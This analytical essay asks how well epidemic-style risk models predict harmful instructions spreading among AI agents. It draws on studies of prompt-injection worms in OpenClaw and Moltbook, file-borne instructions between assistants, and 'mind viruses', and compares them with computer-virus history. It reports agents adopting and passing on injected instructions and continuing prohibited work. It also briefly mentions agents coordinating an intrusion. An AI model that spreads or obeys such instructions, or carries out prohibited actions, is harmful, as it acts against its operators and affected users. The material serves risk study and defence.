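# Whether AI Risk Models Match the Systems They Describe

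## What an AI risk model claims about the world

An AI risk model is an explicit account of how an AI system could lead to harm, including where the problem starts, how it spreads or grows, and what might stop it. Some risk models are purely verbal, while others assign a probability and a severity to every step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats risk modeling as two tasks that belong together: building a scenario that runs from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely and how severe it is. Regulators have begun to ask for risk models. Under the EU AI Act's code of practice, developers of the most advanced systems are expected to model risk with "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define them, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes.

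*AgentWorm* (2026), a security study, makes a typical claim about OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, which are programs that let a language model read messages, use tools and act for their owner. The study projects how one harmful instruction would spread among 40,000 of these agents as each affected agent passes it on to the agents it deals with. In the long run, about 95% of the agents would carry the instruction, even if they all ran on the language model that resisted it best in the tests.

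The 95% claim can be read as a conditional or as a warning about OpenClaw. As a conditional, it follows arithmetically from the model's assumptions about how often agents meet, how often they succumb, and how seldom their operators clean them up, so it can be checked without looking at a real agent. As a warning, the claim is that real agents and operators behave as the model assumes, and that nothing outside the model changes the result. Most people who read "95% of agents" will take it as a warning.

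### The parts of the claim

The *target system* is the part of the world that a model describes. Here it is every OpenClaw agent in use, the chat channels the agents share, and the people who read those channels. A model's *structure* is what it includes and how those things affect each other. This model has a simple structure in which an agent is either affected or unaffected, any agent can meet any other, and an agent can be affected again after its operator cleans it. It leaves out the people who read the channels.

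*Parameters* are the numbers that go into the structure. Each affected agent reaches five others per cycle of interaction (the *contact rate*). An agent that receives the instruction adopts it and passes it on with a probability between 0.40 and 0.84 (the *adoption probability*), depending on its language model. Operators clean up 5% of the affected agents per cycle (the *recovery rate*).

The researchers measured only the adoption probability, and they measured it in a *proxy*, something that people study in place of the target system. The proxy was an isolated testbed running unmodified OpenClaw, where 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The five contacts and the 5% are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If operators clean up half of the affected agents each cycle, the long-run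 share falls to between 37% and 58%. If each agent also reaches only one other per cycle, the instruction dies out. The researchers expect real spread to be slower than in their testbed, because ordinary traffic dilutes the instruction, somebody may notice an odd request and step in, and not every operator keeps the default settings.

A wrong structure is harder to fix than a wrong number, because no choice of parameters will correct it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzed Moltbook, a social media site whose users are AI agents, and found a scale-free pattern of engagement, in which a few hubs attract far more links than the rest. The paper argues that information on such a network has no threshold below which it dies out. If OpenClaw agents are linked in the same way, the reassuring result for one contact per cycle could be wrong even if every parameter is correct. Moltbook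 is an imperfect guide, though, because nobody can fully verify how far its agents act without human direction.

### Spread models, pathway models and test environments

The OpenClaw projection is a *spread model*. Each affected unit can affect others, as in an epidemic, so the harm feeds on itself.

A *pathway model* splits a harm into successive steps and estimates each one. In one version that Jackson and colleagues describe for AI-assisted cyberattacks, the modeler estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete the chain of steps, and how much damage follows. With invented numbers, 200 attempts a year, a 2% chance of completing the chain and $1 million of damage per success give an expected loss of $4 million a year. The model represents AI's effect as *uplift*, the amount by which its help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Some pathway models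 are Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it suits a one-way chain from capability to damage but fits badly when existing victims lead to new ones.

A *test environment* is a smaller or simpler copy of the target system, such as a practice network for cyberattacks. Researchers put an AI system into it and watch what happens, so they need no equations for the target system. The resulting claim about the world is that the original would behave like the copy. Scores on capability tests can lead to a similar inference. Touzet and colleagues argue that such a score is an input to a risk model, where it serves as a proxy for the hazard and does not measure real-world impact. Different kinds of model can also be combined. In the OpenClaw case, a spread model uses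 a number from a testbed, and an error in either one affects the headline figure.

### Verification, calibration and validation

*Verification* checks that a model's equations or code do what their authors intended. The OpenClaw projection passes at least a rough version of this check. For the most resistant language model, five contacts times 0.40 gives 2.0 new cases per affected agent per cycle. Converting the per-cycle figures to continuous rates gives ln 3 for spread and −ln 0.95 for clean-up. Their ratio, about 21, is the *reproduction number* (R0), the average number of agents that one affected agent affects while all others are unaffected. The long-run share of agents affected is 1 − 1/21, or 95%, which matches the published figure.

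*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits data. Forecasters also use the word for agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Nobody has calibrated the OpenClaw projection in the first sense, because there is no outbreak to fit it to.

*Validation* checks whether the model matches its target system well enough for a stated use. A model can do well on the other two checks and still fail this one. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes the standard example, which comes from groundwater modeling. The hydrologist Leonard Konikow and his co-workers re-examined models whose builders had tuned them to past measurements and declared them valid. Models that matched the past well often predicted later conditions very poorly. A later review of five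 such audits found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modelers had misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in it, such as a shift in climate. Checking the code more carefully would not have caught either problem.

Some hydrologists tried to guard against this by tuning the model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually does poorly on the test, so the modelers tune it again, and the test data become part of the calibration.

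The word "validation" can mislead. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential, some called it impossible, and some held that a model can only be invalidated. Much of this disagreement is about how much "validated" implies about a model.

### Why a good fit proves so little

Oreskes and colleagues wrote when computer models were being used to help decide whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. They use "verify" in the strong sense of establishing as true, and argue that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system. Proof requires a closed system, in which every component is established independently and nothing else can intervene. In their example, someone promises that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and work on a paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her promise was sincere but incomplete. If a visitor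 does find her at home writing, he still cannot conclude that it is raining, since she may have stayed in on a fine day.

Models of the earth are open in this sense. Their builders know the inputs only in part, average over detail that may matter, and rely on measurements that involve their own assumptions. When such a model makes a wrong prediction, its builders can't tell from the error alone which assumption was at fault. A correct prediction is in a way harder to interpret, because two errors may have cancelled out or a quite different model might have produced the same output.

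A platform full of agents is at least as open to outside influence, since its operators change settings, developers replace the language models, and people read along. Its agents may also behave alike because of a *common cause*, a shared input or design that affects many of them without any agent influencing another. This is a rival explanation to any model in which behavior spreads between agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic schemes for trading with language models and found that 12 run on the GPT-4 family, so one weakness in a model works on every agent built on it.

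Suppose the number of misbehaving agents climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Contagion produces that S-shaped curve, and so does a faulty shared component that each agent loads at its own time. If the loading times follow a logistic distribution, the two curves can be identical. An observer therefore can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right, yet the two need different remedies. Cutting contact between agents helps against contagion but not against a common cause, which requires a greater variety of underlying models and limits outside the model. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need records of which agents had been in contact with each other before each one changed.

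Oreskes and colleagues argue that observations that agree with a model still give it some support, and that this support is stronger when the observations are numerous and varied. They think models are mainly useful for guiding research, for instance by helping to identify which unknown most needs measuring.

### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker accepts the warning but disagrees about what to test. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she points out that modelers usually know from the outset that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. Trying to confirm the model is therefore the wrong aim, and a dangerous one, because people who see it succeed on one question come to trust it on others where the simplifications do matter. She argues that evaluators should instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. In the sense most relevant to repeated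 use, a model is adequate if people who use it in a given way, under given circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose.

Her running example is a model of the Dutch Rhine delta, built to screen and rank water policies through to 2100. It needed to be only roughly accurate, but fast enough to try many policies. Its builders therefore checked, among other things, whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by plausible amounts. They did not have to show that it represented the delta faithfully.

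The OpenClaw projection provides a test of this view because it could be used both to rank safeguards and to set a danger threshold. The table shows the results of its equations at the testbed's overall adoption probability of 0.63 and at half that value. The halving is arbitrary, but the researchers expect lower success outside the testbed.

| Contacts per cycle | Clean-up per cycle | Long-run share affected, adoption 0.63 | Long-run share affected, adoption 0.315 |
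|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 50% | 51% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 0% |

Either column works for choosing between safeguards, because raising clean-up to 50% beats cutting contacts to one by a wide margin in both. But the choice of column matters for setting a limit. If the rule is that a platform may operate as long as outbreaks die out on their own, a platform with two contacts per cycle and 50% clean-up is over the limit using the testbed's figure and safely under it using half that figure.

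So the same model, with the same error, is good enough for one job and unfit for the other. Jackson and colleagues draw the same conclusion about AI risk models in general, saying that directional estimates may be enough to choose mitigations, while comparing risk with a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound. Many current models cover only a fraction of the ways harm could arise, so their estimates are closer to lower bounds. Climate scientists have already judged models by their use. With the CMIP6 generation of climate models, they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* presents this as an example of evaluation by purpose.

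The ranking holds even if the adoption probability is wrong, but it would not hold if the agents' failures had a common cause. In that case, cutting contacts would achieve nothing, and a cleaned agent might fail again as soon as it reloaded the faulty component. Showing that a model is adequate for ranking therefore takes separate evidence, mostly about structure.

Oreskes and colleagues raised another objection in their notes, long before Parker's article. In a Sandia National Laboratories report on models of nuclear waste sites, P. A. Davis and co-workers had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also asked, if modelers may relax the standard until the model meets it, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?"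 Parker asks evaluators to specify the purpose and what would count as achieving it, which makes the choice explicit but does not settle who should make it.

### Outcomes that nobody wants to wait for

An insurer can test whether a flood model is adequate by checking it against flood records. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, find no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. The catastrophes have not occurred, near misses are poorly documented, and even in cybersecurity, which has the best data, the records are bad enough to make checking difficult. Their discussion of validation centers on the resulting dilemma that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

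Other fields face a similar problem. No one wants a reactor breach just to test a model of how radioactive material drifts. Parker describes the usual alternative, which is to test the model on other materials in other places. She adds that the support may be weak if the test sites are flat and the reactor stands in complicated terrain. For agents, the equivalent would be to watch something harmless spread between them on a real platform. This test has a similar weakness, because operators who ignore a harmless trend may react quickly to a harmful one.

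When people act on a warning, they can no longer observe whether it would have come true. If OpenClaw operators responded to the 95% figure by cleaning up 90% of the affected agents per cycle, the instruction would die out according to the projection's equations. A year without an outbreak would then not show what would have happened with slow clean-up. The workshop did not resolve this problem but proposed partial substitutes for such a test, including sensitivity analysis and experiments on single components of a model.

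## Epidemic models of harmful behaviour spreading between AI agents

Spread models have few parameters, so they suit sensitivity analysis and experiments on single components. In 2026 several research groups measured some of those parameters in AI agents, mostly the adoption probability. The contact rate matters just as much, but researchers know far less about it.

### The SIS model and its threshold

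The OpenClaw projection in *AgentWorm* uses a standard epidemic model called SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible). A susceptible agent can pick up the harmful behaviour from an infected one, and it becomes susceptible again after it recovers. Epidemiologists use the model for diseases that leave no lasting immunity, such as the common cold, and computer scientists later applied it to computer viruses, with mixed success.

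Let x be the share of agents affected at a given moment. The rate β is the number of others that one affected agent would affect per unit of time if all of them were susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate. The share then changes as follows:

dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx

The first term counts new cases. It contains the factor 1 − x because contact with an agent that already carries the behaviour produces no new case. The second term counts recoveries.

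At the start of an outbreak x is close to zero, so cases grow if β is larger than γ and shrink if it is smaller. The threshold is therefore a reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, of 1. If R0 is above 1, cases rise until new cases balance recoveries, when β(1 − x) = γ. The long-run share is then 1 − γ/β, or 1 − 1/R0.

The long-run share barely changes with R0 when R0 is large, but it changes sharply near the threshold of R0 = 1. Raising R0 from 20 to 40 increases the share only from 95% to 97.5%, while lowering it from 1.5 to 1 reduces the share from 33% to zero. Only a very large parameter error or a mistake in the model's structure would therefore overturn the 95% projection.

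### What the trials measured

The projection draws on 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five language models, three routes by which the instruction could reach an agent, and three harmful actions. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model, at 0.40, and Minimax-M2.5 was the least resistant, at 0.84. Instructions delivered through third-party add-ons succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 51% and 55% for the other two routes.

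In each trial, the affected agent could make up to three attempts at persuasion, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The success rate on the first attempt alone ranged from 0.22 to 0.62. A "contact" in the model therefore has to represent a whole trial rather than a single message, and five contacts per cycle means five such trials.

The definition of success, by contrast, makes the success rate too low as a measure of spread. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the instruction, carried out the harmful action and passed the instruction on. But the instruction can spread even if the agent doesn't carry out the action, as happened in some trials. With Kimi-K2.5, the agent passed the instruction on in 55% of trials but met all three conditions in only 40%.

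The researchers assume five contacts per cycle, a 5% recovery rate and uniform mixing, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. They call the contact number "conservative" but derive none of these assumptions from data. They have some evidence for their assumption that every agent is susceptible. OpenClaw has an isolation setting that stopped the instruction in every test, and none of the 50 configuration files they found from users' backups and active deployments had it switched on. However, all of these files were public, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

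### Changing only the contact rate

The projection converts per-cycle figures to continuous rates using β = ln(1 + contacts × success) and γ = −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle). The logarithms preserve the growth over each cycle. For example, if each affected agent adds two new cases in a cycle, the total triples, and a continuous rate of ln 3 also triples it over the same period.

The table keeps success at 0.40 and clean-up at 5% per cycle, and changes only the contacts.

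| Contacts per cycle | R0 | Long-run share affected | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 95% | 0.7 cycles |
| 1 | 6.6 | 85% | 2.4 cycles |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 72% | 5 cycles |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 46% | 16 cycles |
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 12% | 99 cycles |
| 0.13 | 0.99 | 0% | shrinks |

The projection assumes five contacts per cycle. The outbreak dies out if the rate is below about 0.13, almost 40 times lower. The projection does not define a cycle in hours or days, so nobody can directly compare the assumed rate with a real platform's to judge whether an error that large is plausible.

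The assumption is easier to judge as the total number of contacts an agent makes while affected. At 5% clean-up per cycle, an agent stays affected for about 20 cycles on average, so the projection assumes that a typical affected agent tries to persuade about 100 others before its operator cleans it. The threshold is between two and three. Platform logs could in principle show which figure is closer to reality. The speed of the outbreak is much more sensitive to the contact rate than its final size is. Cutting contacts from 5 to 0.5 per cycle still leaves most agents affected in the end, but it makes the early doubling time eight times as long, which gives operators more time to react.

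### Growth per cycle and cases per infection

*AgentWorm* reports two sets of figures as R0, and they differ by a factor of about ten. Multiplying contacts per cycle by the success rate gives 2.0 to 4.2, depending on the language model. This is the number of new cases each affected agent causes in one cycle, and it describes how fast an outbreak grows at first. The ratio β/γ gives 21 to 32, the number of new cases each agent causes over the whole time it stays affected. Only this ratio should be used to test whether R0 is greater than 1, the threshold for an outbreak to persist. With one contact per cycle and a success rate of 0.40, the per-cycle figure is 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the outbreak dies out. The equations give a long-run share of affected agents of 85%.

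Two new cases per cycle over 20 cycles would make 40 cases, so the ratio of 21 needs explaining. In continuous time, a new case starts producing further cases immediately, so a lower rate per agent (ln 3, or about 1.1) is enough to triple the total.

The conversion also makes an assumption about timing. Its threshold matches that of a process in which the behaviour spreads first in each cycle and clean-up then applies to all affected agents, including the newly affected ones. If operators cannot reach newly affected agents until the next cycle, the outbreak grows whenever contacts multiplied by the success rate exceeds the share of affected agents cleaned up per cycle. At 5% clean-up, this lowers the threshold only slightly, from 0.132 contacts to 0.125.

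When clean-up is fast, whether an outbreak grows can depend on whether newly affected agents can be cleaned in the same cycle. Under the published equations, which assume they can, cleaning more than 67% of affected agents per cycle stops the outbreak for the most resistant language model. If new cases escape until the next cycle, no rate of clean-up is enough, because each agent has already affected two others before anyone can clean it. The researchers conclude that the frequency of clean-up alone cannot prevent a large outbreak, which is true if clean-up is delayed but does not follow from the equations behind their curves. Their most reassuring result, which assumes one contact, 50% clean-up and the average success rate of 0.63, also depends on timing. Cases shrink by about 18% per cycle if new cases can be cleaned immediately, but grow by 13% if they escape until the next cycle. Choosing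 between these assumptions would require finding out whether real operators usually intervene before or after an agent first passes an instruction on.

### Messages that weaken or change as they travel

In an SIS model, the tenth agent in a chain is as infectious as the first. *AgentWorm* tested this assumption with 90 relay chains of up to five hops. When agents passed on a pointer to a fixed copy of the instruction, the chains averaged 4.1 or 4.8 hops, depending on the route. When each agent had to write the instruction out again, the average fell to 3.0, and 74% of hops succeeded. The wording became vaguer along the way, and orders turned into suggestions. The projection still applies one success rate to every hop. At its growth rates, a typical affected agent would be roughly five to seven hops from the source by the time the outbreak filled the population, which is at or beyond the trials'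 five-hop limit.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) follows messages over longer chains and defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agents who adopt it pass it on. In the experiment, two agents meet, exchange text messages and then lose their conversation history, keeping only what they wrote to files. The newly affected agents then meet unaffected ones. If the message is passed on in a share p of these meetings, the number of affected agents keeps growing as long as each one meets more than 1/p others.

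The probability p that an agent passed on the message in a meeting depended on where the agent had stored it. Agents that kept it in a file they load at the start of every session passed it on in 55% of meetings, so they would need about two meetings each to sustain growth. Agents that stored it elsewhere passed it on in 17% of meetings and would need about six. A model with a single "affected" state uses one average p for both groups.

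Some messages kept spreading while their content changed. One began by promoting American dominance and ended up saying only that the agents' existence depended on the stability of the computer systems they ran on. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. When agents copied a message word for word, its content mostly survived. So a model may correctly predict how many agents pass a message on and still overestimate how many carry its harmful content.

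Contact with other agents could also help an affected agent recover. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the affected one to delete the message. A population with enough warned agents could therefore recover faster as contact increases. The SIS model cannot represent this with any choice of recovery rate, because it assumes that contact only spreads the behavior and that agents recover at a fixed rate regardless of whom they meet. The size of the warning's effect is uncertain. In *AgentWorm*, which tested different messages and language models, the strongest written warning cut the success rate from 65% to 37%.

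More capable models were not always less susceptible. Papadopoulos and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 immune in these trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An adoption probability measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another model's.

### Separating onset, contact, adoption and recovery

The projections so far start with an agent that somebody has deliberately compromised. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how an outbreak could start without an attacker. The team, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, took up the question after OpenAI agents coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026.

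Their model separates four processes:

- In spontaneous onset, an agent adopts a prohibited plan during ordinary work, without having received one.
- Contact carries the plan to another agent.
- Adoption means that the recipient continues the plan.
- Recovery returns an affected agent to safe behavior, either because it corrects itself or because someone resets or isolates it.

Onset can matter even when it is very rare. If each decision has a chance p of producing a prohibited plan, the chance of at least one in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at one in 10,000, this chance is 63% after 10,000 decisions and nearly 100% after 100,000. The formula assumes independence, but Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster, in which case a common cause could affect many agents without any contact between them.

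The course of an outbreak after the first case depends on R0, which here is contact rate × adoption probability ÷ recovery rate. For populations with several types of agent, the model replaces this single number with a table of how many agents of each type an affected agent of a given type goes on to affect. R0 is then the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which cases multiply per generation once the mix of types among affected agents has settled. Suppose each affected agent hands its work to two others before it recovers, and that half the population adopts harmful plans 85% of the time and the other half 40%. If the two halves mix freely, R0 is 1.25. If each type meets only its own kind, the average number of contacts stays the same, but R0 is 1.7 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, so an outbreak can sustain itself only in the first half.

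The experiment tested adoption in 20 scenarios of administrative and technical work, such as releasing software or handling medical messages. It used four main model routes, each a language model as served by a particular provider. Each route faced each scenario once under each of three conditions: a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or an unfinished work history heading towards the same prohibited action, with an instruction to continue. A log that the agent could not alter recorded whether it carried out the prohibited action.

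| Model route | Harm on normal task | Harm on direct request | Harm after exposure to the work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never starts something harmful may thus readily continue it, so a clean record on normal tasks is little guide to its behavior after exposure. The middle column, which covers direct requests, helps distinguish contagion from obedience. The Qwen model obeyed direct requests almost as often as it continued harmful work, and the work history changed its behavior in only three scenarios, once towards safety. For deepseek-v4-flash, the work history changed behavior in nine scenarios, all towards harm, which would rarely happen by chance.

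With one run per condition, the small percentages are very imprecise. Finding no harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%, so 20 tasks are far too few to estimate the rate of a rare event. The exposure was also artificial, because a model modified to refuse less wrote the histories and each recipient was given its history as its own earlier work. A message from another agent might carry less authority. When deepseek-v4-flash received only part of a history, it caused no harm, but it never completed the safe alternative either. It timed out or left the task unresolved, so the absence of harm cannot count as recovery.

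Wu and colleagues include a table that matches each quantity in their model to the evidence for it. Harm on normal tasks is only a rough proxy for spontaneous onset. Harm after exposure captures prohibited actions that agents carried out, but misses agents that adopted the plan or passed it on without acting. The table lists no measurements of contact rates, recovery rates or R0, and Wu and colleagues call for experiments on instrumented groups of agents to measure them. An audit of public test platforms found some paths along which supposedly separate agents could exchange data, but the existence of a path does not show that agents made contact through it.

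If the probability of harm after exposure equaled the adoption probability, an outbreak would need more than 1.05 handoffs per affected agent through the most susceptible route and more than 2.5 through the least susceptible. The experiment cannot show whether any real system exceeds these thresholds.

### When a few agents do most of the spreading

An average R0 can hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people, at work and in private life, who each have their own AI assistant. The assistants never communicate directly, so a harmful instruction can spread only when one assistant writes it into a file that another later reads. In 12 large runs, each with 30 assistants and three contaminated files at the start, the instruction reached 60% to 100% of the assistants.

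Of the 318 affected assistants, 53% affected no others, while the 20% that spread the instruction most accounted for 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders affected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. Some assistants were affected too late to spread the instruction, but even among those affected in roughly the first half of a run, 43% affected no others.

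Epidemiologists describe such unevenness with a *dispersion* parameter k, estimated by fitting a negative binomial distribution to the number of others each case infects. James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues popularized this approach in 2005. A very large k means that cases differ only by chance, as in a Poisson distribution, while a k below 1 means that most cases infect few or none and a few infect many. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, k was 0.79 overall, but 0.37 for the model Kimi-K2.6 and above 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures don't estimate k for real users, because they rest on three runs per model and the researchers designed the workflows that determined who read what. But all the models faced the same workflows, so the difference between them suggests that unevenness depends on agents' behavior as well as on the network.

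Variation in how many new cases each case causes matters most at the start of an outbreak. An outbreak from a single seed dies out if every case the seed causes also dies out, so the chance of extinction, q, satisfies q = exp(−R0(1 − q)) for Poisson spreading and q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k) for the negative binomial. The table shows the solutions for R0 = 2, so each case causes two new cases on average in every row.

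| Spreading | Dispersion k | One seed dies out | Ten separate seeds all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (Poisson) | very large | 20% | almost never |
| As in the shared-file runs overall | 0.79 | 55% | 0.2% |
| As with Kimi-K2.6 | 0.37 | 70% | 3% |
| Very uneven | 0.1 | 89% | 31% |

The SIS equation leaves out the possibility that an outbreak dies out by chance. It treats the infected share of a large population as a smooth quantity, so any initial infection grows if R0 is above the threshold. But even at the R0 of 21 in the OpenClaw projection, an outbreak starting from a single agent would die out about 65% of the time if the dispersion parameter k were 0.1.

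How unevenly a harmful instruction spreads affects what an observer can conclude from the absence of outbreaks. Suppose an instruction enters a platform on five separate occasions and dies out each time. With R0 = 2, the chance of this is about 0.03% if spreading is even, so the observer could reject that value. If spreading is very uneven, the chance is 56%. The observer therefore needs an estimate of k, which measures the unevenness, to tell whether the platform was safe or lucky.

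The shared-file runs differ from the SIS model in other ways too. The number of affected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, rather than exponentially. In the study's smaller simulations, exposure limited the spread more than adoption did. Only 18% to 55% of uncontaminated assistants' reads involved a contaminated file, but 69% to 100% of those that read one took up the instruction. Files also outlast the state of the assistant that wrote them. One file went on affecting new readers for 41 steps, so resetting its author would not have ended the exposure. A recovery rate that counts only cleaned assistants would therefore make clean-up look more effective than it is.

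The main experiments relied on an outside server that restored the full instruction at each hop. In a variant without the server, assistants that carried the instruction left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, although the later figures are based on very few files. A high success rate at the first hop can therefore be a poor predictor of the rate at the fifth.

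### Contact patterns on Moltbook

Some real contact data exist for Moltbook, the social media site for AI agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the site's first three and a half days and finds that participation was very uneven and that 93.5% of comments received no reply. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a small group of agents started an exceptionally large number of interactions, and that highly connected agents tended to interact with less connected ones. The data in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which run to February 8, 2026, contain about 1.8 million comments from 18,285 accounts and posts from 38,830 accounts, so more than half of the accounts that posted never commented.

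Moltbook's agents clearly do not mix uniformly, but it is harder to tell whether assuming they do overestimates or underestimates how far an outbreak would spread. Hubs contribute most to an outbreak when they both receive and send a lot. An agent that writes to thousands but reads almost nothing is dangerous if the outbreak starts with it, but it will rarely pick up the instruction from another agent. Researchers would need to know what Moltbook's agents read to find out which kind of hub it has, and comments and replies record only what the agents wrote.

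Simulations suggest that the spread of a behaviour could depend heavily on which agents start it. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated how four language models behave in a game where agents settle on a shared word. They then added agents that always used a rival word. On the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, the median share of these agents needed to overturn the established word was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had few connections. For most models, the established word was easier to overturn in populations on a network than in uniformly mixed ones, although sparse networks usually reached agreement more slowly. Choosing a word is not harmful behaviour, and agents may need more persuasion to do something prohibited, but the result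 undermines the idea that assuming uniform mixing is always cautious.

The short exchanges on Moltbook may also lower the adoption probability. The trials in *AgentWorm* allowed repeated attempts and long conversations, so their success rates may be far too high for a post that nobody answers. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a similar situation on a local copy of Moltbook. Their method for generating messages had worked in direct conversation but failed there, because the agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. The one moderate success combined a message with conventional malicious software. On the real site, the researchers found several attempts but no sign of very successful spread.

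Moltbook is an imperfect proxy. It is unclear how independently its agents act, and OpenClaw agents also work in group chats and on dozens of messaging platforms, where they may know each other and hold longer conversations.

### What an illustration or a bound permits

The researchers do not present these models as forecasts. *AgentWorm* uses its projection to put the threat in context, and argues that such weaknesses deserve study before anyone exploits them, even if real spread is slower than projected. Papadopoulos and colleagues call their chain a toy model. Wu and colleagues describe R0 as a quantity to estimate for each deployment, one that a test of a single handoff cannot measure.

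This defense is reasonable, and it supports conditional claims, such as that an outbreak can sustain itself in a uniformly mixed population if affected agents each try to persuade about 100 others before clean-up and 40% of those attempts succeed. It also supports using the model to decide what to measure next in OpenClaw, which would be contacts per affected agent and the delay before clean-up, but it doesn't support using the 95% figure as a warning about OpenClaw.

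Unlike an illustration, a bound requires all of a model's errors to push the result in the same direction. The OpenClaw projection probably overstates spread by taking success rates from an undisturbed testbed and treating every agent as vulnerable, but it may understate spread by ignoring hubs and leaving out agents that pass the instruction on without acting on it. The researchers say that their 50% clean-up scenario bounds the effect of attentive operators, but operators could be faster than that. A true upper bound on the long-run share would be of little use, because it is obvious without a model that the share is 100% with frequent contact, full susceptibility and no clean-up.

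A limit on contacts could be more informative. If affected agents each expose fewer than one new agent, on average, before they recover, the spread cannot sustain itself even if every exposed agent adopts the behaviour. The average must be taken over the agents likely to be affected, because an average over all agents would understate the role of hubs. The limit would not stop the behaviour from starting independently in other agents, or from appearing in many agents at once through a common cause. But an operator with good records could check whether the limit holds without knowing the probability that an exposed agent adopts the behaviour, which changes with every new model and message.

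## How earlier spread models fared against real outbreaks

Researchers have hardly any outbreaks among AI agents to check a spread model against, but they have long records of computer viruses, internet worms and human epidemics. They modeled many of these with the SIS equation or close relatives of it, and in several cases someone recorded numerical predictions early enough to compare them with what happened.

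### Viruses that neither exploded nor died out

Around 1990, many viruses spread between PCs on diskettes. P. S. Tippett predicted that each virus would multiply exponentially until it had infected about 20% of all computers. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, a 1992 paper by IBM researchers Kephart and White, compared this prediction with incidents in a large, stable population of company PCs. Staff reported infections centrally as they found them, so the counts did not depend on memory.

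An exponential curve fitted to data from the first three quarters of 1990 had a doubling time of 4.7 months and matched the data very well. It predicted a ninefold increase in incidents by the end of 1991. The actual increase was 2.5-fold, which a straight line would have predicted more accurately. The doubling time also kept growing, although Tippett's theory treats it as constant. It was 1.8 months in a survey covering mid-1989 to mid-1990, four to five months in data from 1990, and 12 months in 1991. The total number of incidents is an imperfect test of his theory, which concerned copies of a single virus, because the total also rose as people wrote new viruses. But the records for single viruses did not fit the theory either, since some were rising, others were stable and one was nearly extinct.

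The low level of infection was as puzzling as the slow growth. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports about one incident per quarter for every thousand PCs in well-prepared organizations, a rate that had barely changed for years. Suppose the share of computers infected at a given moment, which is a different measure, was also about one in a thousand. With uniform mixing, the long-run share is 1 − 1/R0, so R0 would have to be about 1.001. At 0.999 the virus would die out, and at 2 it would infect half of all computers. One virus might have an R0 just above 1 by chance, but it is hard to believe that dozens did.

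Kephart and White looked for the model's error in its assumptions about which computers contact each other. From 1991 they applied the SIS model to random graphs, grids and tree-like networks, where a computer can infect only its neighbors. On a grid, machines in the middle of an infected patch have only infected neighbors, so the patch grows only at its edge and more slowly than exponentially. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the slow spread to local exchange of software. To explain the low infection rates in well-protected businesses, they proposed a "kill signal", in which people who find an infected machine also have its neighbors checked, so recovery spreads along the same links as infection.

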